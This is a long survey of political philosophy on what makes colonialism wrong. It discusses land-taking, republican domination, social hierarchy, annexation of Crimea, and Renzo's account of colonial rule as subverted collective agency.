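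Miller himself explains the Irish case by Ireland's strong, explicitly anti-British national identity. He doubts that distinctive political priorities, which Stilz mentions in the case of Scotland, are usually enough to mark out a people. Norwegians and Swedes probably had much the same political values when they separated in 1905, and Scottish values differ little from those of northern England. He argues that language, history, customs and sometimes religion also hold a people together. He adds that a shared national identity helps people trust one another, and that democracy needs this trust.

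He is probably right about why many peoples become alienated from their rulers. But the reason people want to govern themselves need not be what entitles them to. Stilz can agree that language and memory often lead people to affirm one state rather than another, and still hold that their affirmation is what matters morally. Her view also fits India better than a theory based on a common culture does. The people who demanded independence in 1930 had many languages and religions, and had learned to act together largely by organizing against British rule.

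Stilz's reliance on organization creates a problem that Miller's approach avoids. A people conquered last year, whose villages had never shared a government, might have no representative body through which to make a claim. The conqueror could prevent one from forming by banning political parties. Stilz can object to the ban because it violates freedom of association. But if the conqueror allows parties and nobody has yet formed one, the villagers may still regard the newcomers as intruders in the place where they live.

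## The taking of land, 2016 to 2023

Those villagers' obvious complaint is that the land is theirs. In 1992 Australia's prime minister, Paul Keating, said of the country's Aboriginal people that "it was we who did the dispossessing". *Territorial rights and colonial wrongs* (Ferguson and Veneziani, 2020) quotes the speech to show how central land is to the usual explanation of why colonialism was wrong. Ypi thinks this explanation fails because empires used the standard theories of territory to defend what they took.

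### Ypi's challenge

Some theories base a people's right to territory on what it does with the land. Locke required labour and Vattel efficient use, and both concluded that settlers could take hunting grounds. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held in 1625 that foreigners could take over unproductive soil even inside another people's territory. Ypi argues that describing indigenous land use more fairly does not solve the problem, because these theories also limit how much land anyone may keep. When newcomers arrive without land, earlier owners have to "downsize". She quotes Simmons's remark that, on such a theory, Native Americans who refused to give way were innocently ignorant of a moral duty. Their ignorance might excuse their resistance but would not reduce the newcomers' fair share.

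In other theories, territory belongs to whoever governs it justly, which leaves badly governed peoples open to a civilizing mission. Stilz's right of occupancy seems to avoid both problems, because people have it simply by living blamelessly in a place and building their lives there. Ypi objects that this right explains why nobody may evict them, but not who may govern them. An empire could replace farmers' government without violating the right, as long as it left them on their farms.

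Colonizers could also leave the existing government in place and claim the use of resources. Grotius thought that a people owned the river running through its territory, but that the flowing water was common to all and foreign merchants had a right of passage. The East India Company began as an association of just over a hundred merchants with permission to sail an ocean supposedly open to everyone. According to Ypi, it worked alongside Indian authorities for a long time without threatening to remove them.

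She therefore gives attachment to land no independent moral weight. She compares it to a friend's liking for red clothes, which matters when choosing a birthday present even though red is not the only colour worth wearing. A fair political association might likewise accommodate how a people uses its land without assuming that the people already had a right to it. The comparison makes the attachment seem trivial, but a people that loses its land may also lose its livelihood and its government.

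### Moore's two wrongs

Moore argues that colonialism could involve two wrongs. One is political domination, in which an outside group rules a people and so prevents it from governing itself. She thinks this disrespects its members because it implies that they are unfit for self-government or that their group is the wrong kind to have it. The other is the taking of land, which is essential only to settler colonialism. She suspects that philosophers overlooked this wrong because they used "colonialism" for both British India and Australia.

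Expulsion is the easiest case to explain, but many indigenous people who stayed where they were also say that they lost their land. Suppose a people fishes a river and hunts in the woods beside it. Thousands of settlers arrive, clear the woods and fence the banks. Nobody makes the original inhabitants leave, but they can no longer live as they did. Moore argues that they needed control over the place to protect their shared life from rapid and unwanted change. One migrant would not have threatened that life and might have had a good reason to come, but it does not follow that thousands may come.

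The wrongs of foreign rule and settlement can each occur without the other. Britain ruled India without settling it as heavily as it settled Australia, while in Hawaii settlement came before foreign rule. Guillery (2023) notes in *Separating the Wrong of Settlement from the Right to Exclude* that settlers made up 55 percent of the islands' population by 1890, eight years before the United States annexed them. He quotes the Hawaiian writer Haunani-Kay Trask, who said that her people had lost their religion, their chiefly government and their "lands and waters" within a century of Captain Cook's arrival in 1778.

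The remedies differ too. A colonial power can end its domination by leaving or by sharing power, but land is harder to give back, because many of the settlers' descendants were born on it and have no other home. Moore thinks removing them would be a grave injustice. She suggests compensation, the return of some public land, and rights to use land that other people now occupy, though she doubts that these would make up for the loss. Coburn and Moore, discussing the Algonquin land claim in Canada, distinguish the powers included in a right over territory from the area it covers. A people might therefore recover control of hunting across a wide region without evicting anyone.

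The two wrongs may still have a common source. Moore objects to mass settlement partly because it takes away people's control over their collective life, and she objects to domination for nearly the same reason. A critic could say that both are ways of committing a single wrong, the loss of self-determination. But suppose an empire moved a people to equally good land and let them govern themselves there. Moore can say that they would still have lost their home, while on the critic's view they would have little left to complain about once they had settled in.

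### Settlers and immigrants

An argument based on numbers might also condemn large-scale immigration. Guillery describes an apparent dilemma in which either peoples have a right to keep outsiders off their territory or settlement itself is not wrong. He reports that Moore, in a 2019 article on the taking of territory, accepts a right to exclude.

That need not make every newcomer a colonizer. Moore, in *Colonialism and the Taking of Territory*, distinguishes cases of necessity from other cases, which would give refugees a stronger claim than land speculators. She also describes settler colonists as people who move in groups to reproduce their own society, whereas most immigrants join the society they find. The distinction matters in Hawaii, where many of the newcomers were plantation workers with little control over the land. If only the number of newcomers mattered, these workers would share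 the blame with the planters.

Guillery tries to explain why settlement is wrong without appealing to a right to exclude. He argues that people depend on fairly stable customs to find their way in the world, and that some of these customs involve using particular land. Settling there can therefore be wrong if it disrupts those customs, unless the settlers have an equally strong interest in that particular place. This gives the inhabitants a claim to stability but not to control. He adds that a right to self-determination does not by itself include a right to land, since a book club can run its own affairs without owning any.

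His proposal should appeal to people who favour open borders, but it protects a people less well if its way of life is already changing. Suppose a hunting people has decided to clear its forest and farm it. If settlers cleared and farmed the forest first, they might disrupt few customs that would have lasted, but they would still have taken land the hunters were about to use.

### A defence of acquisition

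Ferguson and Veneziani defend the older idea that the land belonged to the people who lived on it. They treat territorial rights as a kind of property, including the rights to use the land, make laws there and control who enters. Individuals may acquire land and pass some of these rights to a state, or a group may acquire it together. Either way, colonizers who took the land committed something like theft. They agree with Valentini that such violations also happen outside colonialism, but Ferguson and Veneziani think colonialism always involves them.

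On this theory, colonizers did not violate the inhabitants' territorial rights if the inhabitants had never acquired the land, held more than they were entitled to, or validly gave it away. Ferguson and Veneziani find the last possibility the least plausible historically. In 1621 Dutch merchants seeking nutmeg slaughtered and enslaved 10,000 to 15,000 people in the Banda Islands. Where colonizers did sign treaties, they often obtained consent by fraud or threats, which made it invalid.

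Ferguson and Veneziani argue that the inhabitants had acquired the land, because Locke's standard was too strict and he misapplied it through prejudice. A rule of continuous use, for example, would stop anyone from owning a nature reserve or a keepsake in storage. Simmons holds that hunting, fishing and seasonal migration can establish ownership. On the weakest standard that Ferguson and Veneziani consider, a people only has to make clear to others that it claims a definite area, and armed resistance makes this very clear. Their theory also covers peoples whom theories of just government leave out, such as isolated groups of a few families in the Amazon basin who neither have nor need a state.

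Ferguson and Veneziani say that the duty to make room for newcomers depends on fair shares and not on need. In their example, Bob leaves his comfortable house, sits on Alice's doorstep and eventually goes hungry. It would be kind of Alice to feed him, but she does not owe him part of her home. They argue that even if everyone were entitled to an equal share of the world's resources, the colonizing nations already had more than the peoples they colonized. A poor settler's claim was against his rich compatriots. Even if the colonized peoples had more than their fair share, that surplus could not justify taking nearly everything from them. In 2000, reservations and tribal territories covered less than 3 percent of the United States.

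The comparison of shares is the weakest part of this defence. Native Americans had far more land per person than the English, which is why Locke thought America had room for settlers. Ferguson and Veneziani reply that shares should be equal in value, not in area. But they do not estimate the values, and a forest may be worth a different amount to hunters than to wheat farmers. Their point about the scale of the taking is stronger because it does not depend on how the shares are calculated.

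They also consider a people that had stolen its land from a neighbour before the Europeans arrived. In their view, Europeans who then take the land are wronging the neighbour but not violating the rights of the people living there, who never had a valid title. On this view, a conquered people's complaint depends on what its ancestors did. English common law has a better rule for lost property, under which someone who finds a jewel can generally keep it against everyone except the owner. A people could likewise have a claim to its land against European invaders even if its neighbour had a better one.

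### The burned ships

Ferguson and Veneziani also attack Ypi's own account. In their example, wealthy settlers land on an inhabited coast and make themselves destitute by burning their ships and supplies. They outnumber the inhabitants, who refuse to negotiate. Ypi allows destitute visitors to use some of the land in such a case, and Ferguson and Veneziani argue that this use could extend to most of the territory and last as long as the need does.

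They add that Ypi cannot even condemn the burning. This goes too far, because she requires visitors to negotiate in good faith, and people who make themselves destitute to gain an advantage are not doing so. She also limits the concession to visitors without weapons and to land the residents can spare. But the settlers are still starving, and she does not say whether their claim is weaker because they caused their own hunger.

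Ferguson and Veneziani propose taxing the benefits that owners get from their land and putting the money into a fund for the poor. The owners would keep control of the land. Ferguson and Veneziani concede in a note that the fund would probably need a state or some other collective to run it. If the fund served both visitors and residents, somebody would have to decide how much each side owed, which is the kind of job Ypi gives to common institutions.

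### Nine's repair and Weltman's reply

Nine tries to close the gap in Ypi's account without relying on property. As Weltman sets out her argument, Val and Adrien have agreed to turn a plot of land into a cinema. A newcomer arrives, and Ypi's principles entitle him to equal terms. Because the agreement counts only as a preference, he can reopen the question of how to use the plot, and the cinema may never be built. On a larger scale, settlers could undo a people's whole pattern of land use by a fair procedure. The residents' duties to one another would also conflict with their duties to the newcomers. Nine therefore gives existing relationships, and the obligations they create, moral weight of their own.

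Ypi could answer that a promise binds only the people who make it. Two friends do not gain a right to a field by promising each other to plant it. If Val and Adrien's agreement restricts the newcomer, something must have entitled them to make plans for the plot. This raises the question about territory that Ypi wanted to avoid. Nine's argument more easily supports a weaker conclusion, that newcomers should not lightly make other people break their commitments.

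Weltman objects that many of the communities Nine wants to protect began as settler colonies, and he illustrates this with the example of Germany colonizing Guatemala. Nine cannot easily reply that time has made these communities just, because she argued in earlier work that although settlers' descendants may stay where they live, the original people's right to sovereignty does not fade. That argument suggests that the two groups should share sovereignty if they can. Weltman points out that sharing sovereignty would recreate the conflict Nine found in Ypi's account, because citizens would have duties both to their existing community and to a people with a rival claim.

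The rule about the jewel gives Nine a better reply. Guatemala's political community can have a claim against Germany without having an equally good one against the Maya, whose ancestors the Spanish conquered. The Maya also differ from the stranger who interrupts Val and Adrien's plans, because their claim is older than the Guatemalan state, so other citizens made their plans on land that was already in dispute. The Maya and other Guatemalans still have to work out how to share power, but that gives Germany no right to take over in the meantime.

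### Rule without settlement

Suppose a colonial power sends no settlers, takes no minerals and lets every farmer keep her fields, but makes all the laws. Moore can condemn this as political domination, though not as a taking of land. Ferguson and Veneziani say it still violates rights that come with owning the territory, including the rights to make laws there and to trade freely.

Their answer depends on how owning land leads to a right to make laws. If individual owners pass that right to the state by consent, the theory faces Valentini's objection that few citizens of any state have consented to it. The theory would also imply that a labourer who never owned a field has less to complain about than her landlord, although the foreign laws bind them both.

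If the people acquired their territory as a group, the labourer shares the complaint. But ownership alone does not seem to give anyone authority over the people who live on the land. A foreign company could buy every farm in a valley at a fair price without gaining the right to try the villagers for murder. A defender of the theory could reply that the farmers sold only their farms, and the people as a whole kept the right to make laws. But that right looks much like the self-determination that Moore says political domination denies.

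Ferguson and Veneziani mostly confine their argument to historical colonialism, in which the rulers usually took land or resources. Valentini imagines Sweden taking over Canada. The Swedes could leave every house, farm and forest with its present owner, and Canadians who still objected would be objecting to who governed them.

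## Domination, 2017 to the present

Republican philosophers can explain why Canadians might care who governs them. "Republican" here refers to a tradition going back to ancient Rome, not to the American party. A Roman slave lived at the will of a master, or *dominus*. Even if a kind master let him do almost anything, the Romans did not count him as free, because he acted only with his master's permission.

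### The kind master

Philip Pettit, who has done more than anyone to revive this idea, sets out its modern version in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). On his definition, one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do these things. Suppose an employer could sack a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She is not free, because she can speak only as long as her employer allows it.

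Domination matters most when it affects what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, what to say and whom to associate with. People are free if law and custom protect these choices well enough that they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People can be dominated without knowing it. A woman who learns years later that a neighbour could have had her arrested whenever he liked was unfree at the time, even if she felt safe.

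Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, applies this idea to benign colonial rule. He imagines a benevolent colonial government whose laws protect its subjects from one another, so that no landlord or employer dominates them. But only the government's good will keeps it from withdrawing that protection or treating them very badly itself. The subjects therefore suffer what he calls public domination, even if the government never harms any of them.

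This is an objection to colonial rule itself, since it does not depend on any atrocity. But it does not identify a wrong distinctive to colonialism, because Pettit makes the same complaint about a benevolent despot or local elite. The only difference he notes is that in the extreme colonial case none of the subjects may have any part in government.

### Dominating a people

Pettit is a normative individualist, but he can object to the domination of a people even when their own government treats them well. For example, a small country might hold fair elections but need a foreign ambassador's approval for every budget its parliament passes. Its citizens control their government, but the ambassador can overrule them whenever he likes.

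Pettit uses "a people" to mean the individuals whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to act. They need not share a culture, and the state can be as rudimentary as a tribal authority. This definition covers many of the societies that Europeans colonized. According to Gädeke's *The Domination of States* (2016), Pettit thinks that every people has a claim against outside domination, but that among states, only those that represent their people do. He says it would be "madness" to defend the independence of an oppressive state as an ideal. The slave-keeping African kingdom that caused difficulties for Buchanan's theory would again have no claim of its own against a European conqueror.

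Gädeke argues that even people under a despot keep some power to act together, above all to found a new political order. A foreign state that dominates their government also dominates them in this respect. The argument helps with the case Valentini left out, in which people oppose both their tyrant and a foreign army. They can complain that the foreigners now control what they may put in the tyrant's place.

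A foreign power might still reduce domination overall by protecting people from their rulers or from one another. Gädeke rejects this defence because it treats domination as a single act whose benefits might outweigh its harms, when it is a continuing relationship. If a kind master buys a slave from a cruel one, he is still a master. She is right that the benefits do not remove the objection, but they may outweigh it. A slave who understands what slavery is could still reasonably prefer the kind master.

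### Arbitrary power in the Caribbean

In *Colonialism, Injustice, and Arbitrariness*, Vittorio Bufacchi (2017) thinks colonial violence reveals the type of power that made colonialism unjust. He criticizes Ypi, Moore and Valentini for mentioning the violence only to set it aside as contingent. His focus is on masters who abused their power, rather than on the kind master whose power can seem harmless because he never abuses it.

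His main evidence comes from the English sugar colonies. In 1661 the Barbados Assembly passed an act for governing enslaved Africans, whom it described as "heathen" and "brutish". The act recognized that they needed protection from the "Arbitrary, cruell and outrageous wills" of their masters. In practice, a master who killed a slave while punishing him suffered no penalty, and one who killed a slave wantonly faced only a fine he could easily evade. A 1675 law in the Leeward Islands was meant to make owners pay compensation for slaves they had "frivolously" killed.

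Bufacchi also describes the diaries of Thomas Thistlewood, who settled in Jamaica in 1750 and worked as an overseer before buying land and slaves of his own. Thistlewood recorded floggings, degrading punishments he had invented, and his sexual abuse of 138 enslaved women. According to the historian Trevor Burnard, slave owners used such violence to show who was in control.

Bufacchi concludes from this that violence enforced arbitrary power, and that arbitrary power was the injustice. He offers this to defend Ypi against Valentini's criticism. Many governments lack their subjects' consent, but he thinks colonial rule differs because its laws were arbitrary.

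The Caribbean evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. It mostly concerns private owners' power over Africans whom traders had brought there, rather than a foreign government's power over a territory's inhabitants. Bufacchi replies that slavery was an integral part of colonialism and that the native population suffered the same fate. But slave owners had similar power in the United States long after its independence, so this kind of power was not peculiar to colonies. The evidence better supports Pettit's worry about relying on good will, because Barbados gave masters almost unlimited power and many used it to torture people.

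### Remaking the world order

Plamenatz and other writers of 1960 saw empire as the rule of one country over another. In *Worldmaking after Empire*, Adom Getachew (2019) argues that many anticolonial leaders saw it as one symptom of a racial hierarchy that ran through the international order. She studies Black politicians and thinkers such as Nkrumah in Ghana, Julius Nyerere in Tanzania, Michael Manley in Jamaica and the American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois. Black Perspectives' *The Impossibility of Black Sovereignty* points out that these thinkers called empire a form of enslavement, much as republicans use the slave as their central example of unfreedom.

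Getachew calls this hierarchy "unequal integration". Europeans brought other peoples into international society through treaties that imposed heavy obligations on them and gave them few rights in return. Even independence did not always bring equal standing. Ethiopia and Liberia belonged to the League of Nations on more burdensome terms than European states did. After allegations of slavery in Liberia, an international commission recommended replacing African district officials with Americans or Europeans.

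Nkrumah said that independence meant much more than a flag and an anthem. As Getachew tells it, leaders like him tried to change the international order. They helped establish a right to self-determination at the United Nations in 1960. They also proposed federations in Africa and the Caribbean, so that small new states would depend less on their former rulers. In the 1970s they campaigned for a New International Economic Order, which included trade preferences for poorer countries and help in diversifying their economies. The African federation failed partly because leaders such as Nnamdi Azikiwe of Nigeria feared losing autonomy to a strong central government.

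These campaigns make sense if the aim was to escape domination, since a country can have its own government and still be at another's mercy. But some of the leaders' complaints do not fit Pettit's definition. On his view, only agents can dominate, although unfair structures can make it easier for them. Nkrumah mainly worried about outsiders who exploited a new state's economic dependence, while Nyerere and Manley were more concerned that the prices of their countries' exports kept falling relative to those of their imports. If world cocoa prices fall because thousands of farmers have planted more trees, no agent has exercised power over Ghana.

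In a reply to critics, Getachew accepts that arbitrary power cannot be the only measure of unfreedom. The historian Merve Fejzula had pointed out that the League of Nations strengthened imperial intervention in Ethiopia and Liberia while claiming to restrain arbitrary power there. Getachew answers that anticolonial leaders also complained of exploitation.

In a review of the book, Shuk Ying Chan (2019) asks whom non-domination is supposed to protect. The right to self-determination helped new states against their former rulers, but it also let them deny self-government to their own minorities. Nigeria, for example, crushed Biafra's attempt to secede. A state protected from foreign powers can still dominate its own citizens, so a consistent republican has to object to both kinds of domination.

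### Self-determination as opposition to hierarchy

Mike Gadomski's *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination* draws on Getachew's history to rethink what self-determination is for. Many philosophers treat it as collective autonomy, in which a people acts on its own will much as a person does. They then have to explain who belongs to the people and how millions of individuals who disagree can have one will. Gadomski doubts that large modern states, even democratic ones, achieve anything like this.

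He proposes instead that the point of self-determination is to prevent hierarchy and domination between groups. On his view, we should judge a group's claim by asking who holds power over whom and how they got it. The people who feel this power and want to resist it are the group that can claim self-determination, and they need not show that they share a culture or a common will. This gives a simple reply to Miller, who asked what made Mozambique more than a district of Portugal. The Portuguese had already picked out Mozambicans as a group by ruling them as subordinates.

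Gadomski adds that imperial governments can easily exploit ideas of self-rule that ignore hierarchy. Woodrow Wilson, the American president who helped found the League of Nations, praised self-determination but opposed it for peoples he considered unfit. Indirect rule in northern Nigeria likewise combined local self-rule with subordination.

A defender of autonomy could agree with all this and say that hierarchy is bad because it stops a people from acting on its own will. Gadomski replies that his conception is easier to apply and harder for imperial powers to abuse. These are good reasons to look for hierarchy in practice, but they do not explain why hierarchy is wrong. It is also not always easier to identify the group. European settlers in Algeria felt threatened by the prospect of majority rule and wanted to resist it. Gadomski allows that a group can be mistaken about whether it is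 being oppressed, so its feelings alone cannot show that it is.

### Kolodny and social inferiority

On one account, hierarchy is wrong because nobody should have to live as another person's inferior. Niko Kolodny (2024) calls this value "noninferiority" and argues in *The Pecking Order* that many familiar political ideas depend on it. He takes inspiration from republicans but thinks they misunderstand their own examples. In his view, the main trouble with a kind master is that he is the slave's superior, rather than that he could interfere with the slave.

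People can be inferior because others have power over them, have more power than they do over third parties, or get more respect without deserving it. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, says that these relations hold only between individuals. On this view, an Indian under British rule could be inferior to the officials who governed him, and arguably to the British voters who could influence those officials when he could not, but not to the British state itself.

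Kolodny's appeal to social hierarchy explains colonial racism better than Pettit's theory does. Kolodny imagines a law that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on Black people, although both penalties deter attackers equally well. White people gain no extra power or safety, but the law still treats them as more important. He also discusses an example from Gädeke's later work, in which a taxi driver passes a Black customer and picks up a white one. Gädeke considers this part of a system of domination. Kolodny replies that the driver has no power to interfere with the customer's choices, so the wrong is better described as social hierarchy.

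Pettit objects that inferiority, as Kolodny describes it, depends too much on attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks that on Kolodny's view, enough good will from Torvald or enough defiance from Nora would end her inferiority. If he is right, the view also implies that a colonized people could end its subjection simply by refusing to feel inferior, which would be a strange result.

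The objection is weaker against colonial rule than against a marriage like Nora's. A well-meaning husband might never use his legal power, but a colonial government has to tax, judge and punish people. Pettit himself accepts that officials must often use their power to keep a state going. Kolodny thinks such officials remain superiors unless conditions such as accountability and equal influence offset their power. Indians under British rule had neither, even if the district officer treated them politely.

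### Powerful neighbours

Luxembourg could not defeat a French invasion. If France dominates Luxembourg simply because it could interfere, every small country with a strong neighbour seems to live under something like colonial rule. Pettit reports that Kolodny takes this objection further, arguing that enough people acting together could overpower anyone, so domination would be everywhere and inescapable.

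Pettit replies by distinguishing an existing agent that could interfere from one that might come into being. If three of Luxembourg's neighbours might one day unite against it, the seriousness of that risk depends on how likely it is. They do not dominate Luxembourg now, because they have not formed an alliance with the power to act.

That answers Kolodny's objection but not the one about France, because the French state already exists and its leaders know they have an army. To answer that objection, republicans need to rely on how freely a state could interfere. Pettit's extreme case of domination is a power that someone can use without loss, difficulty or opposition. France would face resistance from allies, lost trade and perhaps a long occupation if it interfered. By contrast, a British official in northern Nigeria could veto an emir's decision as a routine part of his job.

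Domination between states is therefore a matter of degree, and alliances and international law can reduce it. Some strong states dominate weak neighbours that they can punish with little loss to themselves, and Nkrumah would have welcomed a theory on which this is wrong. But a state that dominates its neighbour need not be its colonial ruler. To distinguish colonial rule from other domination between states, republicans would have to add a condition, such as Renzo's requirement of legal authority.

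### Votes inside the empire

An empire might try to end domination by giving its subjects equal votes, as France does in Stilz's imaginary annexation of Libya. Kolodny's theory gives little reason to object to this. Pettit explains that, on this theory, two people have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the result, assuming that every pattern of other votes were equally likely. Kolodny accepts that this assumption is unrealistic and that a permanent minority could have equal influence in this sense, so Libyans could count as equals of the French even if they lost every vote to them.

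Pettit's higher standard is the tough-luck test. Suppose a government decides to build a prison near a woman's home. If the political system gives everyone a fair share of control, she has good reason to see the decision as bad luck rather than hostility or indifference towards her. Libyans would not have good reason to see it that way if French voters kept putting France's prisons in Libya. But Libyans might pass the test without becoming independent if courts and regional governments protected them well.

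Republicans can still object to how the union began. Pettit points out that everyone now has to live under some state, so a state does not dominate its citizens merely because they cannot avoid living under one. He makes an exception for an invader that forces people under its rule. France would therefore dominate Libyans by annexing them, even if it gave them votes the next day. It is less clear from this exception whether France would dominate their grandchildren. Pettit thinks citizens must be free to leave their country, but a Libyan's leaving would not free Libya from French rule.

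Gädeke's idea is a better reply. Libyans had the power to found a political order of their own, and equal votes in a much larger country would not give it back. But the people of Yorkshire cannot found their own state either, and few people think England dominates them. A republican has to explain why Libyans still count as a people after the annexation. Pettit's definition doesn't help, because it counts everyone under the same state as a single people. Gadomski would look for a remaining hierarchy, and he accepts that the right to self-determination is dormant where none exists. If the union became fair, republicans would have to accept it or borrow another reason for independence, such as Stilz's claim that people need to affirm their institutions.

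A defender of the union could also argue that independence only replaces one master with another. Following the philosopher Thomas Simpson, Kolodny claims that a people strong enough to control its government would also be strong enough to dominate each citizen. Pettit compares such a people to drivers, who together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road but have no common plan for attacking cyclists. Voters can likewise remove a government without being able to turn together on one person. But a majority can elect leaders who promise to crush a region such as Biafra, so independence ends domination only if the new state also protects its minorities.

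### Rulers who obey the law

A colonial power could instead limit itself by publishing clear laws, applying them equally and letting independent judges overrule its officials. This is a serious problem for Bufacchi, who uses the political theorist Frank Lovett's definition of arbitrary power. Lovett considers power arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone do not constrain it from outside. The Barbados act did not effectively constrain masters, because they could ignore it. But honest courts might constrain a colony's rulers, and then Bufacchi would have no objection to foreign rule there.

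Pettit would still object. He argues that the rule of law stops a state from singling people out, but not from choosing whatever general laws it likes. A parliament in London could tax salt throughout India, and even if honest judges enforced the tax on everyone equally, Indians would still be subject to Parliament's will. To escape domination, they would need to share control over the laws, through elections and the freedom to challenge the government in court, in the press and on the streets.

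Suppose, though, that a treaty fixed the colony's laws and an international court enforced them. If the court or the states that signed the treaty could revise those laws at will, they would be the colony's new masters. If nobody could revise them, no agent would have the power that domination requires, but the inhabitants would still live under foreign laws that they could not change. Their complaint would be that they lack self-government, the kind of autonomy that Gadomski hoped to do without. Getachew leaves room for this complaint, since she says that non-domination describes only the international side of anticolonial self-determination and that the leaders she studied also wanted democratic self-rule at home.

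## Subverted collective agency: Renzo's account, 2019

Renzo thinks that colonies suffer a distinctive wrong, and he tries to identify it. People in a colony can live under foreign laws they cannot change, but so can people in a province that a neighbour has annexed or in an independent country whose president takes orders from abroad.

### Crimea

Renzo begins by improving Ypi's account to meet Valentini's objection about ordinary states, arguing that consent is the wrong test. Most French people support their institutions and take part in them, whereas most Algerians rejected membership of the French political community. Ypi could therefore say that colonial powers, unlike most ordinary states, rule people against their will, which is worse than ruling them without their consent.

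He thinks the improved version still covers too much. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014 and has governed it as part of Russia since then. It cites a referendum with an official result of 96.77 percent in favor of joining, but Russian troops already controlled the peninsula, and Renzo reports a consensus that the figure is unreliable. On his reading, Russia forced Crimeans into an association against their will. But he says no commentator on Crimea had called this colonialism, so forced association cannot be what sets colonial rule apart.

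His remark about commentators was probably close to the truth among scholars at the time. *Fish or Fowl?*, an essay arguing that Ukraine belongs in colonial studies, notes that most scholars would call Russia an empire but few consider Ukraine a colony. The historian Maksym Sviezhentsev describes his 2020 dissertation as the first work to apply settler colonial theory to Crimea.

The remark is no longer true. In 2022 the Yale historian Timothy Snyder published "The War in Ukraine Is a Colonial War", and he told Democracy Now! that colonialism has always involved denying that another people or its state is real. He later said in *‘Russia’s war in Ukraine will be seen as colonial war’* (Bendas, 2023) that Russia meant to conquer, dominate, displace and exploit. The Crimea Platform, a diplomatic forum that Ukraine set up, accuses Russia of "actively colonizing" the peninsula, citing estimates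 that Russia has moved in more than 500,000 of its citizens while about 48,000 people have left.

Definitions of colonialism also differ. Weltman's covers any case in which one political group takes control of a territorially distinct group without its consent, which would seem to include Crimea. Renzo can still defend his classification, since people sometimes call a war colonial only to condemn it. But he can no longer rely on how people use the word, and has to show that annexation and colonial rule affect a people differently.

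### Coma and hypnosis

Like Stilz, Renzo thinks that people who maintain common institutions can act as a group. Some philosophers explain this by shared intentions, and others by procedures such as voting that combine many choices into one decision. Renzo does not choose between these explanations. He needs only the point they share, that a group's decisions are its own because of how its members take part in making them.

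Renzo argues that self-determination has two conditions, which he introduces by considering a single person. The agency condition requires the ability to deliberate, decide and act, which someone in a coma lacks. The authorship condition requires that the person's decisions come from her own deliberation. Someone under hypnosis can intentionally walk to a window and open it, but she fails this condition if the hypnotist decided that she would.

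A colonized people is like the person under hypnosis. Its members keep a set of political institutions running, even if reluctantly, by obeying laws, paying taxes and cooperating with officials. Renzo concludes that they remain a distinct group agent. But the colonial power decides, wholly or partly, what those institutions do.

Under direct rule, the laws express the colonizer's decisions. Indirect rule is harder for the theory, because local people keep some influence. In the Indian princely states, for example, hereditary rulers governed under British supremacy. Renzo replies that hypnosis can also be partial. If a hypnotist leaves you some control but significantly shapes your choice, you and the hypnotist are co-authors of the decision.

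### Cameron's reform

In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, passed a Native Authority Ordinance that set up local authorities. He said he wanted traditional leaders to run local government in a form people understood, and that he hoped to "initiate participation by the indigenous people in the Government of the country". The hope proved unrealistic, but Renzo asks what would have been wrong with British rule if it had come true, because a theory that can't answer this implies that one kind of colonial rule is not wrong. He answers that Tanganyikans would still have shared the authorship of their laws with the British.

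But sharing authorship does not always mean losing autonomy. Portugal is not a colony of the other European Union governments, even though they help make the fishing rules that bind Portuguese boats. In Renzo's own example of the couple raising children, the husband willingly shares authorship of the family's decisions.

Renzo could answer that Portugal joined the Union and may leave it, and that it has a vote on the rules for everyone else's boats. Tanganyikans never agreed to share their decisions with Britain and had no part in Britain's. This is a good answer, but shared authorship alone does not explain the wrong. The answer relies on the lack of consent and reciprocity, which are Ypi's ideas.

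It is also unclear which group lost its authorship. Tanganyika had no common government before Germany conquered it in the late nineteenth century, so there was no Tanganyikan people whose agency Britain could subvert. Renzo could say that Britain wronged each of the smaller communities whose leaders now answered to the governor. The people of Tanganyika as a whole would have a complaint only once they were committed to making decisions together.

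### A right to be in control

Renzo says that colonial rule "subverts" a people's capacity for self-determination, which he defines by two conditions:

- **Control:** another political community controls the people's collective deliberation, so that its members' own contributions have no weight in it, or at most limited weight.
- **No right against it:** the people has no right against this treatment.

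The control condition, as worded, is weaker than the argument from hypnosis, under which any significant outside influence is objectionable. In the colony Cameron hoped for, the inhabitants' views might have carried considerable weight in local affairs. To count this case as colonial, Renzo has to say that those views still had limited weight because the governor could overrule the inhabitants.

The second condition explains why Renzo does not count every puppet government as a colony. Suppose a foreign power bribes a country's president, blackmails its ministers and tampers with its voting machines until it regularly gets the laws it wants. It controls the country's deliberation without legal authority, so the victims can demand an apology and compensation. A colony cannot, because the colonial power is legally entitled to overrule it. A colony also cannot sign its own treaties, so it loses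 control over what other countries owe it.

Renzo argues that threats do not meet even the first condition. In his example, an employee who opens a safe because a robber threatens to kill her children still decides what to do, and people could ask whether she decided well, whereas if the robber hypnotizes her, the decision is no longer hers. Like the threatened employee, a country that signs a trade agreement because gunboats are waiting offshore is coerced, but its own members or leaders have weighed the danger and chosen.

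Indirect rule also often worked by threat. A chief in Tanganyika who dropped a proposal because he expected the governor to reject it was reasoning about a danger, much as the employee does, whereas hypnosis bypasses reasoning altogether. Renzo's best reply is that the governor could do more than make a choice unattractive. He could change the law with his own signature, while a gunboat captain needs somebody else to sign. But this reply distinguishes colonial rule from coercion by the governor's legal power, and the comparison with hypnosis adds little.

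### Colony or province

Renzo argues that an annexed people loses its agency as well as its authorship. It no longer has its own political institutions. If its members can vote and deliberate at all, they do so as members of the state that absorbed them. Renzo compares this to a coma. The annexing state may then treat them terribly, as Indonesia did in East Timor, or as regular citizens, which is how he describes Russia's treatment of Crimeans. That description is too generous if Crimea Platform is right about the repression of ethnic Ukrainians and Crimean Tatars.

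On Renzo's account, the Swedes in Valentini's takeover example seem to annex Canada rather than colonize it, because they give Canadians an equal part in decisions. Canadians still have a serious complaint, but it differs from that of a colonized people. For the example to describe a benign colony, Canada would have to keep its parliament, and a kindly Swedish governor would have to be able to lawfully reject any bill.

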